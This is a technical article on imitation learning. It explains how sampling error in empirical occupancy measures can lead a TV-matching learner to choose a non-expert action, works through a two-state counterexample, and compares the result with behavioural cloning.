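# How sampling error in expert occupancy measures leads imitation learners to wrong actions on rare states

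## Imitation learning from a finite set of demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The recordings replace the numerical reward used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Engineers use imitation learning when they can demonstrate or describe good behaviour but cannot write a reward that captures it. Standard examples are driving, helicopter flight and robot control.

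An imitation learner has a finite set of demonstrations, so it can only estimate what the expert does and how often the expert visits each state. Some methods use only the expert's actions, while others also try to match how often the expert visits each state. When a method tries to match these frequencies, sampling error can push the learner towards an action the expert never took, even in a state where the demonstrations include the expert's choice.

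### The decision process

Theorists usually study the problem in an episodic Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each episode has a horizon of $H$ steps. The environment draws the first state from a fixed distribution $\rho$. At step $t$ the agent observes its state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and earns a reward $r_t(s_t,a_t)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state from a distribution $P_t(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

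A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. Because the rule may change with time, the same state at step 3 and at step 7 poses two separate problems, and a demonstration that passes through it at step 3 gives no information about step 7. The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

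which lies between 0 and $H$.

The learner never sees the rewards. It has a dataset $D$ of $N$ trajectories, each a list of the states and actions from one independent episode played by the expert's policy $\pi^E$. It uses this dataset to produce a policy $\hat\pi$, and the imitation gap, $J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)$, measures its success. The gap is random because $\hat\pi$ depends on which $N$ episodes were recorded. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, average it over all the datasets the expert might have generated. They also assume a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Much of the theory shares that assumption, and it makes the failure above more striking, since a single recorded visit is enough to show the learner the right action.

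### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the probability, at each step, that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action:

$$d_t^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Its use lies in a simple identity. To find the expected reward, multiply each state-action pair's reward by the probability of that pair, and add:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_t^{\pi}(s,a)\,r_t(s,a).$$

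The value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. It is not linear in the policy, because the choice at step 1 changes the probability of every later state, and the probabilities multiply across steps. Suppose that at some step the expert is equally likely to be in state A, where the reward is 1, or state B, where it is 0, while the learner is in A only 45% of the time. The learner's expected reward at that step is 0.05 lower than the expert's. Over 100 such steps, its total is 5 below the expert's 50.

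Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function, including the one the learner does not observe. The policy can also be recovered from its occupancy measure. Dividing $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ by the total probability of state $s$ at step $t$ gives $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ wherever that probability is positive. Ho and Ermon (2016) use this one-to-one correspondence in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, for a related setting with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards.

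Not every table of probabilities is an occupancy measure, though. The chance of being in a state at step $t$ has to equal the total flow into it from step $t-1$:

$$\sum_a d_t^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'} d_{t-1}^{\pi}(s',a')\,P_{t-1}(s\mid s',a').$$

The learner estimates the expert's occupancy measure from the demonstrations. If $n_t(s,a)$ of the $N$ trajectories contain the pair $(s,a)$ at step $t$, the empirical occupancy measure is $\hat d_t(s,a)=n_t(s,a)/N$. This estimate is correct on average over datasets, but the counts in any one dataset need not satisfy the flow equation. There may therefore be no policy whose occupancy measure equals the empirical one, in which case a learner that tries to match it can only find the closest occupancy measure that a policy can achieve.

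### Total variation distance and the imitation gap

"Nearest" needs a distance, and the natural one here is total variation (TV). For two distributions $p$ and $q$ on the same finite set it is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is also the largest difference in expectation that any function with values between 0 and 1 can produce:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|=\max_{0\le f\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f]\big).$$

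The two forms agree because the $f$ that maximizes the second form is 1 where $p$ exceeds $q$ and 0 elsewhere. The second form then equals the sum of $p-q$ over the outcomes where $p$ is larger, which is half the total absolute difference because both distributions sum to one. For $p=(0.50,\,0.50)$ and $q=(0.55,\,0.45)$, the first form gives $\tfrac12(0.05+0.05)=0.05$. The second has $f=1$ only on the second outcome and gives $0.50-0.45=0.05$.

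A bound on the imitation gap follows at once. Each $r_t$ is itself a function with values between 0 and 1, so it cannot separate the expert from the learner by more than the worst such function does:

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_t^{\pi^E}(s,a)-d_t^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\,r_t(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{TV}\big(d_t^{\pi^E},d_t^{\pi}\big).$$

A small distance between the two occupancy measures guarantees a small gap in return, but the gap can also be small when the distance is large. It is zero if the states that the two policies visit at different rates all have the same reward, as would have happened in the example if states A and B had equal rewards.

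Papers in this area differ by a factor of two in the distance they use. Xu and colleagues minimise the sum of absolute differences without halving it. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) defines total variation distance as the largest difference over functions with values between −1 and 1, which is twice the quantity defined above. The factor does not affect which policy is closest or results that hold only up to a constant, but it matters when calculating a specific number.

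### Matching as a game against a test function

The second form of TV distance suggests a procedure. Imagine two players. One picks a policy. The other, having seen it, picks a test function $f$ and scores the difference between the policy's average of $f$ and the average in the demonstrations. The first player wants the policy whose worst score is lowest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f_t(s_t,a_t)]-\mathbb{E}_D[f_t(s_t,a_t)]\Big).$$

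Here $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the $N$ recorded trajectories, and $\mathcal F$ is the class of functions available to the second player, often called the discriminator. These expectations are moments, so the procedure is called moment matching, or empirical moment matching when the dataset is finite. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function bounded by 1 in absolute value, the inner maximum equals twice the summed TV distance between the policy's occupancy measure and the empirical one, so empirical moment matching is then TV matching.

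The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward without recovering that reward. They restricted the test functions to weighted combinations of a fixed list of features, so the learner only had to match the expert's average of each feature. Because many policies may match those averages equally well, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the most random distribution over decision sequences that still matches them.

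Ho and Ermon then proved that inverse reinforcement learning, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward it finds, amounts to matching occupancy measures. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), skips the intermediate reward and trains a neural network as the discriminator. It measures the discrepancy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of TV distance. They also noted that, with finite data from a large environment, most entries of the empirical occupancy measure are exactly zero, so a learner that matched them exactly could never enter those states, "simply due to lack of data". They therefore replaced exact matching with a smoother penalty.

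*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) brought these methods and many others into one framework, in which the learner solves a game of the kind above. It proved that a learner who solves the reward-matching game to within an average error of $\epsilon$ per step has an imitation gap of order $\epsilon H$. Linear growth in the horizon is about the best one can hope for. The paper lists "imperfect estimation of expert moments" among several sources of error, alongside imperfect optimisation, but does not work out how much it contributes to $\epsilon$ for a given number of demonstrations, such as $N=100$. The 2022 follow-up, which has the same first author, states explicitly that the earlier framework assumed the demonstrations allow arbitrarily good estimates of the expert's moments, so its bounds cover only optimisation error.

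Putting the estimate back in takes one step. Let $\pi^{M}$ be the policy that comes closest to the empirical occupancy measure. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the expert is at most its distance from the data plus the data's distance from the expert. The expert's own policy was among the candidates, so $\pi^{M}$ fits the data at least as well as the expert does. Hence

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi^{M})\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{TV}\big(d_t^{\pi^E},\hat d_t\big).$$

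Everything on the right-hand side is sampling error in the data, which even a perfect optimiser would not reduce. For a deterministic expert, Swamy and colleagues (2022) bound each term on average by a constant times $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, so the gap is at most of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also has a separate term for this sampling error, equal to twice the largest error in the estimate of the expert's value over all the rewards under consideration. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents imitation as matching two occupancy measures and treats the choice of discrepancy between them as the central question.

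The expert fits the data imperfectly, and $\pi^{M}$ may fit them better. The argument does not establish whether a better fit means better behaviour.

### Behavioural cloning, and what each method needs to know

Behavioural cloning is the older and simpler approach. It treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct label, and trains a predictor. With finitely many states, the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely is just a ratio of counts. Writing $n_t(s)$ for the number of trajectories that are in state $s$ at step $t$,

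$$\pi_t^{BC}(a\mid s)=\frac{n_t(s,a)}{n_t(s)}\quad\text{if } n_t(s)>0.$$

Where $n_t(s)=0$, the demonstrations contain no expert action to copy. Xu and colleagues define the cloned policy as uniformly random there, but any other rule would fit the demonstrations equally well.

Suppose a deterministic expert passes through a state in 45 of 100 episodes. Cloning estimates the probability of the expert's action there as 45/45. If chance had produced 55 visits, the estimate would be 55/55, which gives the same policy. TV matching would have a different target in each case. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) explains this difference: cloning only has to match actions, whereas a matching method needs the expert's occupancy measure, and any estimate of that measure is affected by the environment's randomness. With unlimited demonstrations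 both approaches can recover the expert's policy, as Xu and colleagues point out, but their results diverge when the data are finite.

The approaches also differ in what they need besides the data. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, distinguish three settings. In the no-interaction setting, the learner has only the $N$ trajectories. In the known-transition setting, it also knows $\rho$ and every $P_t$, so it can compute how often any policy would visit each state. In the active setting, it starts without a dataset but plays $N$ episodes itself and may ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches.

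Cloning works in the first setting. TV matching needs the second, or a good simulator, because the learner's own occupancy measure must be computed or estimated before it can be compared with the expert's. With this extra information, one might expect TV matching to do at least as well as cloning.

### Two errors in a finite dataset

If the expert occupies a state with probability 1/2 at some step, the expected count in 100 demonstrations is 50, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}=5$. More than a third of all datasets have a count that differs from 50 by at least 5, and only about 8% have a count of exactly 50. A count of 55 is therefore ordinary, and from it the learner estimates a frequency of 0.55 instead of the true 0.50. For a common state, this sampling fluctuation is of order $1/\sqrt N$, so it shrinks slowly, and cutting the standard deviation of the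 frequency from 0.05 to 0.005 takes 10,000 demonstrations.

Now take a state of probability 1/100. The chance that all 100 demonstrations avoid it is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. When that happens the learner has no record of the expert's action there at that step. The total probability of all such states is the missing mass. If $p_t(s)$ is the probability that the expert is in state $s$ at step $t$, its expected value is

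$$\sum_s p_t(s)\,\big(1-p_t(s)\big)^N\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal S|}{eN},$$

since no single term can exceed $1/(eN)$, whatever the value of $p_t(s)$. Rajaraman and colleagues give the same rate, of order $|\mathcal S|/N$. A task with 100 equally likely states comes very close to the bound at $N=100$: on average the expert spends 37% of that step in states the dataset lacks. With 1,000 demonstrations the figure drops below one in ten thousand. (The common state of the previous paragraph contributes practically nothing, as its chance of never appearing is $2^{-100}$.)

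A rare state can suffer from either error, depending on whether it appears in the data. The state of probability 1/100 appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets and at least twice in another 26%. When it appears at least twice, its recorded frequency is at least double its true probability, but the data still show the expert's action there, and a deterministic expert always takes that same action.

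When cloning a deterministic expert, the only source of error is the missing mass, the probability of states absent from the demonstrations, though one wrong guess can lead to more unfamiliar states, where errors compound. Matching is also affected by random fluctuations in how often the observed states and actions appear. Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that this would slow matching down, because a policy chosen to fit the frequencies may depart from the expert's action even at a state where the data includes that action. Swamy and colleagues settled the conjecture in 2022 with a task that has two states and two actions.

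## A two-state example in which the wrong action fits the data better

The task comes from the appendix of the 2022 paper by Swamy and colleagues, who use it to prove that empirical moment matching can lose reward of order $H/\sqrt N$ even with a perfect optimiser. Only one decision affects the reward, and the demonstrations almost always include the expert's action there. For some datasets the matching learner takes the other action anyway, because that brings its occupancy measure closer to the one estimated from the demonstrations.

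The paper's informal example is a flight that sometimes passes, by chance, through an area full of trees. If the demonstrations happen to contain more of these flights than the expert makes on average, a learner that reproduces the recorded frequency has to choose actions that lead into the trees.

### The task

The example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, a1 and a2. Both actions are available at every step. An episode starts in state 2 with probability $q=1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and in state 1 otherwise. With 100 demonstrations, $q$ is 0.1, so about ten of them start in state 2.

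At step 1, three of the four combinations of state and action lead to a fair coin toss between the two states. The exception is a2 at state 2, which keeps the agent in state 2:

$$P_1(\cdot\mid 1,\text{a1})=P_1(\cdot\mid 1,\text{a2})=P_1(\cdot\mid 2,\text{a1})=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\qquad P_1(\cdot\mid 2,\text{a2})=(0,1).$$

From step 2 onwards, both states are absorbing, meaning that the agent stays where it is whatever it does. The reward is 1 in state 1 at every step from step 2, under either action, and 0 otherwise. The expert always takes a1.

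(The running text of the appendix says at one point that a2 at state 2 earns the reward, and later it places the learner's mistake at state 1. The equations put the reward in state 1 and the mistake at state 2, and the proof needs them that way round.)

A policy for this task specifies an action for each of the $2H$ combinations of state and step, but only the action in state 2 at step 1 matters. There, a1 gives the agent a 50% chance of reaching the rewarding state and staying in it for the remaining $H-1$ steps, while a2 gives it no chance. With $H=10$, the expected return from state 2 is 4.5 under a1 and 0 under a2. The expert has a 50% chance of reaching the rewarding state from either state, so its expected return is $(H-1)/2$, also 4.5.

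### What the demonstrations record

Only two numbers from the dataset matter here. The first is $\hat q$, the share of the $N$ demonstrations that start in state 2, which is the empirical counterpart of $q$. The second is $\tfrac12+\delta$, the share that are in state 2 at step 2. The true probability is one half, so $\delta$ is sampling error and can have either sign. Because the states are absorbing, each trajectory stays where the coin toss put it, so the share in state 2 remains $\tfrac12+\delta$ at every step up to $H$.

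The expert took a1 at step 1 in every demonstration, and by the flow equation any policy that always takes a1 at step 1 is in state 2 exactly half the time at step 2. In the demonstrations, the share is $\tfrac12+\delta$. So unless $\delta$ is zero, no policy can match both the recorded actions and the recorded state frequencies, and a learner minimising the distance to the empirical occupancy measure has to trade error in one against error in the other.

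When the transitions are known, the learner has enough information to determine which of the two is wrong. Action a1 leads to a fair coin toss, and the expert takes a1 at both states in the data, so the learner could compute the expert's true frequencies exactly (replay estimation is built on this idea). Empirical moment matching instead uses the recorded frequencies as its target.

### The loss as a function of one probability

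Let $p$ be the probability that the learner plays a1 at state 2 in step 1. The expert has $p=1$, and the wrong action corresponds to $p=0$. The loss is the sum over all steps of the absolute differences between the learner's occupancy measure and the empirical one, which is twice the summed TV distance. The learner can copy the expert everywhere else without increasing this loss, as shown below, so the loss depends only on $p$.

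At step 1, the learner is in state 2 with probability $q$, so it visits the pair (state 2, a1) with probability $qp$ and (state 2, a2) with probability $q(1-p)$. The data contain the first pair with frequency $\hat q$ and the second with frequency zero. The absolute differences for these two pairs sum to $|qp-\hat q|+q(1-p)$. State 1 adds $|q-\hat q|$, which the learner cannot influence because it does not control where episodes start.

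At step 2 the learner can have reached state 2 by losing the coin toss or by having played a2 there:

$$\Pr(\text{state 2 at step 2})=\frac{1-q}{2}+q\Big(\frac p2+(1-p)\Big)=\frac12+\frac{q(1-p)}{2}.$$

So a learner that always plays a2 at state 2 raises its probability of being there from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12+\tfrac q2$. The data say $\tfrac12+\delta$. The difference is $|\delta-q(1-p)/2|$ for state 2 and the same for state 1, so the loss at step 2 is $|2\delta-q(1-p)|$. Nothing moves afterwards, either in the data or under the learner's policy, and every step from 2 to $H$ contributes the same amount. The total is

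$$L(p)=\underbrace{|q-\hat q|+|qp-\hat q|+q(1-p)}_{\text{step 1}}\;+\;\underbrace{(H-1)\,\big|2\delta-q(1-p)\big|}_{\text{steps 2 to }H}.$$

The step 1 part penalizes visible disagreement with the expert, so it is smallest at $p=1$. When the data over-represent state 2, the second part decreases as $p$ drops below 1, because playing a2 moves the learner's state frequencies towards the recorded ones.

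The formula assumes that the learner plays a1 at all the later steps, where the choice has no effect on the state. Swamy and colleagues justify this with the triangle inequality. If the learner is in state $s$ with probability $d$, the data have it there with frequency $\hat d$, and it plays a1 with probability $x$, then state $s$ contributes

$$d(1-x)+|dx-\hat d|\;\ge\;|d-\hat d|,$$

and $x=1$ achieves the lower bound. Their lemma adds that nothing else does, which is not quite right. When the learner is in a state more often than the data are ($d>\hat d$), any $x$ between $\hat d/d$ and 1 gives the same value. The slip is harmless in this task, because after step 1 neither the reward nor the next state depends on the action.

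### Why the minimum is at the wrong action

Suppose that the data lean towards state 2 by $\delta \ge q/2$. Then $2\delta \ge q \ge q(1-p)$, so the expression inside the last absolute value is never negative and the later steps contribute $(H-1)(2\delta-q+qp)$. This contribution increases linearly in $p$, with slope $(H-1)q$, so following the expert more often (raising $p$) makes the fit at these steps worse.

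Raising $p$ also improves the fit at step 1, but only at a limited rate. The term $q(1-p)$ falls with slope $q$, and $|qp-\hat q|$ cannot fall faster than that either. Together they fall with slope at most $2q$. The whole loss then rises in $p$ with slope at least

$$(H-1)q-2q=(H-3)q,$$

which is positive whenever $H\ge4$. The unique minimiser on the interval from 0 to 1 is $p=0$, so the best-fitting policy never takes the expert's action at this state.

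The value of $\hat q$ hardly matters. If state 2 appears in the data at step 1 less often than expected, the penalty for switching completely to a2 there falls from $2q$ to $2\hat q$. If it appears more often, the penalty stays at $2q$. Suppose $N=100$, so $q=0.1$. With 6 demonstrations starting in state 2, always playing a2 there adds 0.12 to the loss at step 1. With 10 it adds 0.20, and with 14 it still adds 0.20. Beyond the expected number of visits, more recordings of the expert taking a1 don't increase the penalty for a2, even though a single recording is enough to reveal a deterministic expert's choice.

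The original proof also conditions on a lean of $\delta\ge2/\sqrt N$, which is four times the threshold above and would mean at least 70 of 100 demonstrations in state 2. It also requires that at most $\sqrt N$ demonstrations start there. The slope argument needs neither restriction. The restrictions affect only how often one should expect the failure.

A smaller lean towards state 2 produces a smaller version of the same mistake. If $\delta$ is positive but below $q/2$ and $H\ge4$, the learner does best by playing a2 with probability $2\delta/q$, which is just often enough to match the recorded frequency. For example, if 52 of 100 demonstrations are in state 2, then $\delta=0.02$ and the learner plays a2 with probability 0.4, making its own frequency exactly 0.52. If the data lean towards state 1 instead, the learner copies the expert, because no action would take it to state 1 more than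 half the time and playing a2 would only widen the difference.

This also helps to explain the choice of $q=1/\sqrt N$, which makes the shift that a2 can produce comparable to an ordinary sampling fluctuation. The minimiser can then be the wrong action alone instead of a mixture. The learner can also go wrong when state 2 is common. If episodes started in state 2 half the time and 60 of 100 demonstrations were there at step 2, the best-fitting policy would play a2 on 40% of its visits to state 2 and match the 60% exactly.

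### One hundred demonstrations, worked through

Take $N=100$ and $H=10$, so $q=0.1$. Suppose that 10 of the 100 demonstrations start in state 2, the expected number, and that 60 are in state 2 at step 2 and therefore at every later step. Then $\hat q=0.10$ and $\delta=0.10$, which is above the threshold of $q/2=0.05$. The table compares the recorded frequencies with those of a learner that copies the expert and those of a learner that takes a2 at state 2.

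| Step, state and action | In the data | Copying the expert ($p=1$) | Taking a2 ($p=0$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1, state 1, a1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step 1, state 2, a1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Step 1, state 2, a2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each of steps 2–10, state 1, a1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Each of steps 2–10, state 2, a1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The copying learner fits step 1 perfectly. At each of the nine later steps it is off by 0.10 in both states, which costs 0.20 a step and 1.8 in all. The other learner pays 0.20 at step 1, where it lacks the recorded pair and has an unrecorded one in its place. Afterwards it is off by only 0.05 in both states, or 0.10 a step, which adds 0.9. Its total is 1.1. (In halved TV distance the two totals are 0.9 and 0.55.)

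The learner that takes a2 therefore fits the data better, although it gets less reward. It is in the rewarded state 45% of the time instead of 50%, so its total reward over nine steps is 4.05, compared with 4.5 for the expert, which gives an imitation gap of 0.45.

Between the two extremes the loss is a straight line, $L(p)=1.1+0.7p$, so a learner that improves its fit gradually moves steadily away from the expert:

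| Probability of a1 at state 2 | Loss against the data | Loss against the expert's true occupancy measure | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 4.275 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 4.05 |

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner would minimise the quantity in the third column, which is lowest for the expert's action. The second column differs only because ten more trajectories than expected ended up in state 2.

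In this example, a better optimiser makes the result worse, because an algorithm that stopped halfway, at $p=0.5$, would lose half as much reward as one that reached the exact minimum. The general guarantee for matching still holds. It allows a gap of up to twice the summed TV distance between the data and the expert, which is $2\times0.9=1.8$ here, and the actual gap is well below that.

### How a recorded action loses to a coin toss

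All the sampling error in this dataset comes from the 100 coin tosses between steps 1 and 2, which came out 60 to 40. There are no later tosses, but the empirical occupancy measure has a separate entry for every step, so the same 60–40 split appears in it nine times. The loss adds up the differences at all nine steps as though each were separate evidence about the expert, but it counts the disagreement over the action only once, at the step where it happens.

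The horizon therefore decides which error costs more. For the dataset above, but with episodes of different lengths, the two losses are:

| Horizon $H$ | Copying the expert | Taking a2 at state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 10.1 |

At $H=2$ the learner follows the expert, at $H=3$ it is indifferent, and from $H=4$ onward it prefers a2. The number of demonstrations, the recorded actions, and the size of the fluctuation are the same in every row.

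Absorption also makes the learner's first action affect every later step. Suppose instead that the environment chose the state by a fresh coin toss at every step from 2 onwards, whatever the agent did. The data would then contain a new fluctuation at each step, but playing a2 at step 1 would shift the learner's state frequencies only at step 2. This would add 0.2 to the learner's loss and remove at most 0.1, so the learner would copy the expert. The failure occurs only when the effect of an early action lasts as long as the fluctuation it compensates for.

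The same calculation can be done from the side of the discriminator, which picks the test function. Against the policy that takes a2, the best test function bounded by 1 is $+1$ at state 1 and $-1$ at state 2 from step 2 onwards, because the learner is in state 1 more often than the expert is in the data. At step 1, the function is $+1$ on the wrong action at state 2 and $-1$ on the expert's action. The learner minimizes its average of this function, so it behaves as if its reward were the negative of the function.

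That makes state 2 worth $+1$ a step and state 1 worth $-1$, the opposite of the true ranking. The function penalises a2 as heavily as the bound permits, so choosing it over a1 lowers the learner's reward by 2 at step 1. But a2 always leads to state 2, which is worth 1 at each of the nine later steps, while the coin toss after a1 is worth 0 on average. Taking the wrong action in state 2 at step 1 therefore gains the learner a net $9-2=7$. The learner is in state 2 at that step with probability 0.1, so the expected gain is $0.1\times7=0.7$, the amount by which the loss improved. Training the discriminator further would not correct this, because its function is already the best one available to it.

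The data and the loss cause the learner to deviate from the expert, and the true reward only determines whether the deviation does harm. If state 2 gave the reward instead of state 1, the learner would make the same choice from the same dataset and collect 0.45 more reward than the expert. A worst-case proof can place the reward where the deviation hurts, and a learner that knows nothing about the reward has no reason to assume it is elsewhere.

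### A tie is a weaker failure

Xu and colleagues have a simpler example in which TV matching can choose a wrong action at a state that appears in the data. Their task also has two states, but it lasts a single step, and each state has probability one half. Of ten demonstrations, four start in the first state and six in the second. A learner that copies the expert is off by 0.1 in each state, for a loss of 0.2. If the learner instead takes a wrong action 20% of the time in the first state, it matches the recorded 0.4 for the expert's action but puts 0.1 on an action the expert never took. It is still off by 0.1 in the second state, so the loss is again 0.2 and TV matching can choose either policy.

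In the first state, every probability of the expert's action between 0.8 and 1 gives the same loss. In the second, which the data over-represent, only the expert's action is optimal. If the expert's action has reward 1 and the alternative has reward 0, as in the paper's example, a learner that takes the expert's action with probability 0.8 in the first state gets 0.1 less expected reward than the expert. The triangle inequality allowed the same kind of tie at the later steps of the task above, but here the action affects the reward.

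Xu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes by making every state absorbing, so that no action ever changes the state. Each step is then a separate matching problem, and the harm depends on which of the tied policies the learner ends up with. Breaking ties in favour of the recorded action would remove the harm. The same rule would not help in the task of Swamy and colleagues, where copying the expert is worse by 0.7 in the worked dataset and no optimal policy copies the expert.

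The two cases differ in whether the action affects later steps. Xu and colleagues describe the matching loss as coupled across steps, since an action at one step changes the state frequencies that the learner must match later. They present this coupling as a strength because, in other tasks, it can lead the learner to the right action at a state missing from the data. In this example, however, the coupling steers the learner away from an action that the data contain.

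### Behavioural cloning on the same data

Behavioural cloning has no such coupling. Its objective is a sum of separate terms for each recorded decision, so changing the policy at step 1 does not affect the terms for later steps. In the worked example, ten trajectories start in state 2, and the expert takes a1 at step 1 in all of them, so the ratio of counts for a1 is $10/10$. At the later steps the ratios are $40/40$ and $60/60$. The 60–40 split cancels out of these ratios, so the cloned policy is the expert's policy, and its return is 4.5.

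The dataset contains 1,000 recorded decisions, ten for each of 100 trajectories. The matching learner's best-fitting policy contradicts only 1% of them, the ten at state 2 in step 1, but that is the only point where the choice of action matters.

Cloning can still fail on this task, but only if no demonstration starts in state 2. With $N=100$, the probability of that is $0.9^{100}$, about 3 in 100,000. A cloned policy that then chose at random in state 2 would take a2 half the time and lose 0.225 on average, which is half of what the matching learner loses after seeing the expert's choice ten times.

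## How often the two-state failure occurs and how much it costs

In the worked dataset, 60 of the 100 demonstrations ended up in state 2. State 2 gets 60 or more in only about 3% of datasets, so this draw was unlucky. As a result, the learner lost 0.45 of an expected return of 4.5. The average loss in return over all datasets depends on whether smaller, more common fluctuations also mislead the learner. An upper bound on this average holds for every task, and the two-state task comes within a constant factor of that bound.

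### An upper bound for every task

The bound starts from the earlier inequality, in which the imitation gap is at most twice the summed TV distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the empirical one. That inequality requires the matching policy to fit the data at least as well as the expert's policy. Swamy and colleagues wrongly claim that this is true at each step separately. In the worked dataset, the expert's policy fits step 1 perfectly, while the matching policy is off by 0.20. The result still holds because the proof only needs the claim for the sum over all steps, which is how Xu and colleagues state it.

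The remaining question is how far the recorded frequencies usually fall from the true ones. Fix a step, and let $p_s$ be the probability that the expert is in state $s$. A deterministic expert takes one action per state, so its occupancy measure has at most $|\mathcal S|$ nonzero entries, and the number of available actions is irrelevant. The number of demonstrations in state $s$ is a binomial count with standard deviation $\sqrt{Np_s(1-p_s)}$. The average absolute deviation of a random quantity never exceeds its standard deviation. Dividing by $N$ and adding up the states gives

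$$\mathbb{E}\sum_s\big|\hat d_t(s)-p_s\big|\;\le\;\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{N}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|-1}{N}}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is tight when all states are equally likely. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) uses this argument to prove the slightly looser bound $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) gives the version with $|\mathcal S|-1$.

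The left-hand side is already twice the TV distance, so adding up the $H$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^E)-J(\pi^M)\big]\;\le\;H\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|-1}{N}}.$$

This is the earlier bound of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N}$ with an explicit constant. The errors at different steps need not be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

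The gap can never exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only when there are at least as many demonstrations as states. To guarantee an average loss below 1% of the maximum return, the bound requires 10,000 demonstrations for two states and 990,000 for 100.

Han and colleagues also give the exact worst-case error for large $N$, which is $\sqrt{2(|\mathcal S|-1)/(\pi N)}$, or about $0.80/\sqrt N$ for two states. They show that no other estimator that uses only the samples has a smaller worst-case error in this limit, so smoothing the recorded counts can't improve the guarantee much. This result doesn't cover a learner that also knows the transitions.

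### The three events in the lower-bound proof

Swamy and colleagues use the two-state task to prove a lower bound of order $H/\sqrt N$ that holds "with constant probability", meaning a probability that does not shrink to zero as $N$ grows. Their proof shows that three events can occur together.

The first event is that both states appear in the data at every step, which is almost certain when $N$ is large. The second is that at most $\sqrt N$ demonstrations start in state 2, which has probability at least one half because $\sqrt N$ is both the mean and a median of that count. The third is that the share of demonstrations in state 2 at step 2 exceeds one half by at least $2/\sqrt N$. The second and third events are independent because the expert faces the same fair coin toss from either starting state.

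When all three occur, the learner always takes a2 in state 2 at step 1. This lowers its probability of being in the rewarding state from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12-1/(2\sqrt N)$. Swamy and colleagues multiply this drop by $H$ and report a gap of $H/(2\sqrt N)$. Step 1 has no reward, so the exact gap is $(H-1)/(2\sqrt N)$. For $N=100$ and $H=10$, the reported gap is 0.5 and the exact gap is 0.45. This correction does not change the order of the bound.

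The probability in the proof is constant but tiny. The share of demonstrations in state 2 has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt N)$, so exceeding its mean by $2/\sqrt N$ is a deviation of four standard deviations. A normal approximation puts the probability of this at about 3 in 100,000. For $N=100$, the exact probability is about 4 in 100,000. Adding the condition on starting states reduces it to roughly one dataset in 50,000. With fewer than 16 demonstrations the event is impossible, because it would require a share above one. A proof about rates can ignore such constants, but taken literally, these numbers would make the failure too rare to matter much in practice.

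### One standard deviation is enough

The failure is much more common than the proof suggests. The slope argument in the previous section requires only $\delta\ge q/2$. With $q=1/\sqrt N$, this threshold is $1/(2\sqrt N)$, exactly one standard deviation. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least that much with probability 0.16, about 5,000 times the probability of the four-standard-deviation lean. Swamy and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from the loss function in that section.

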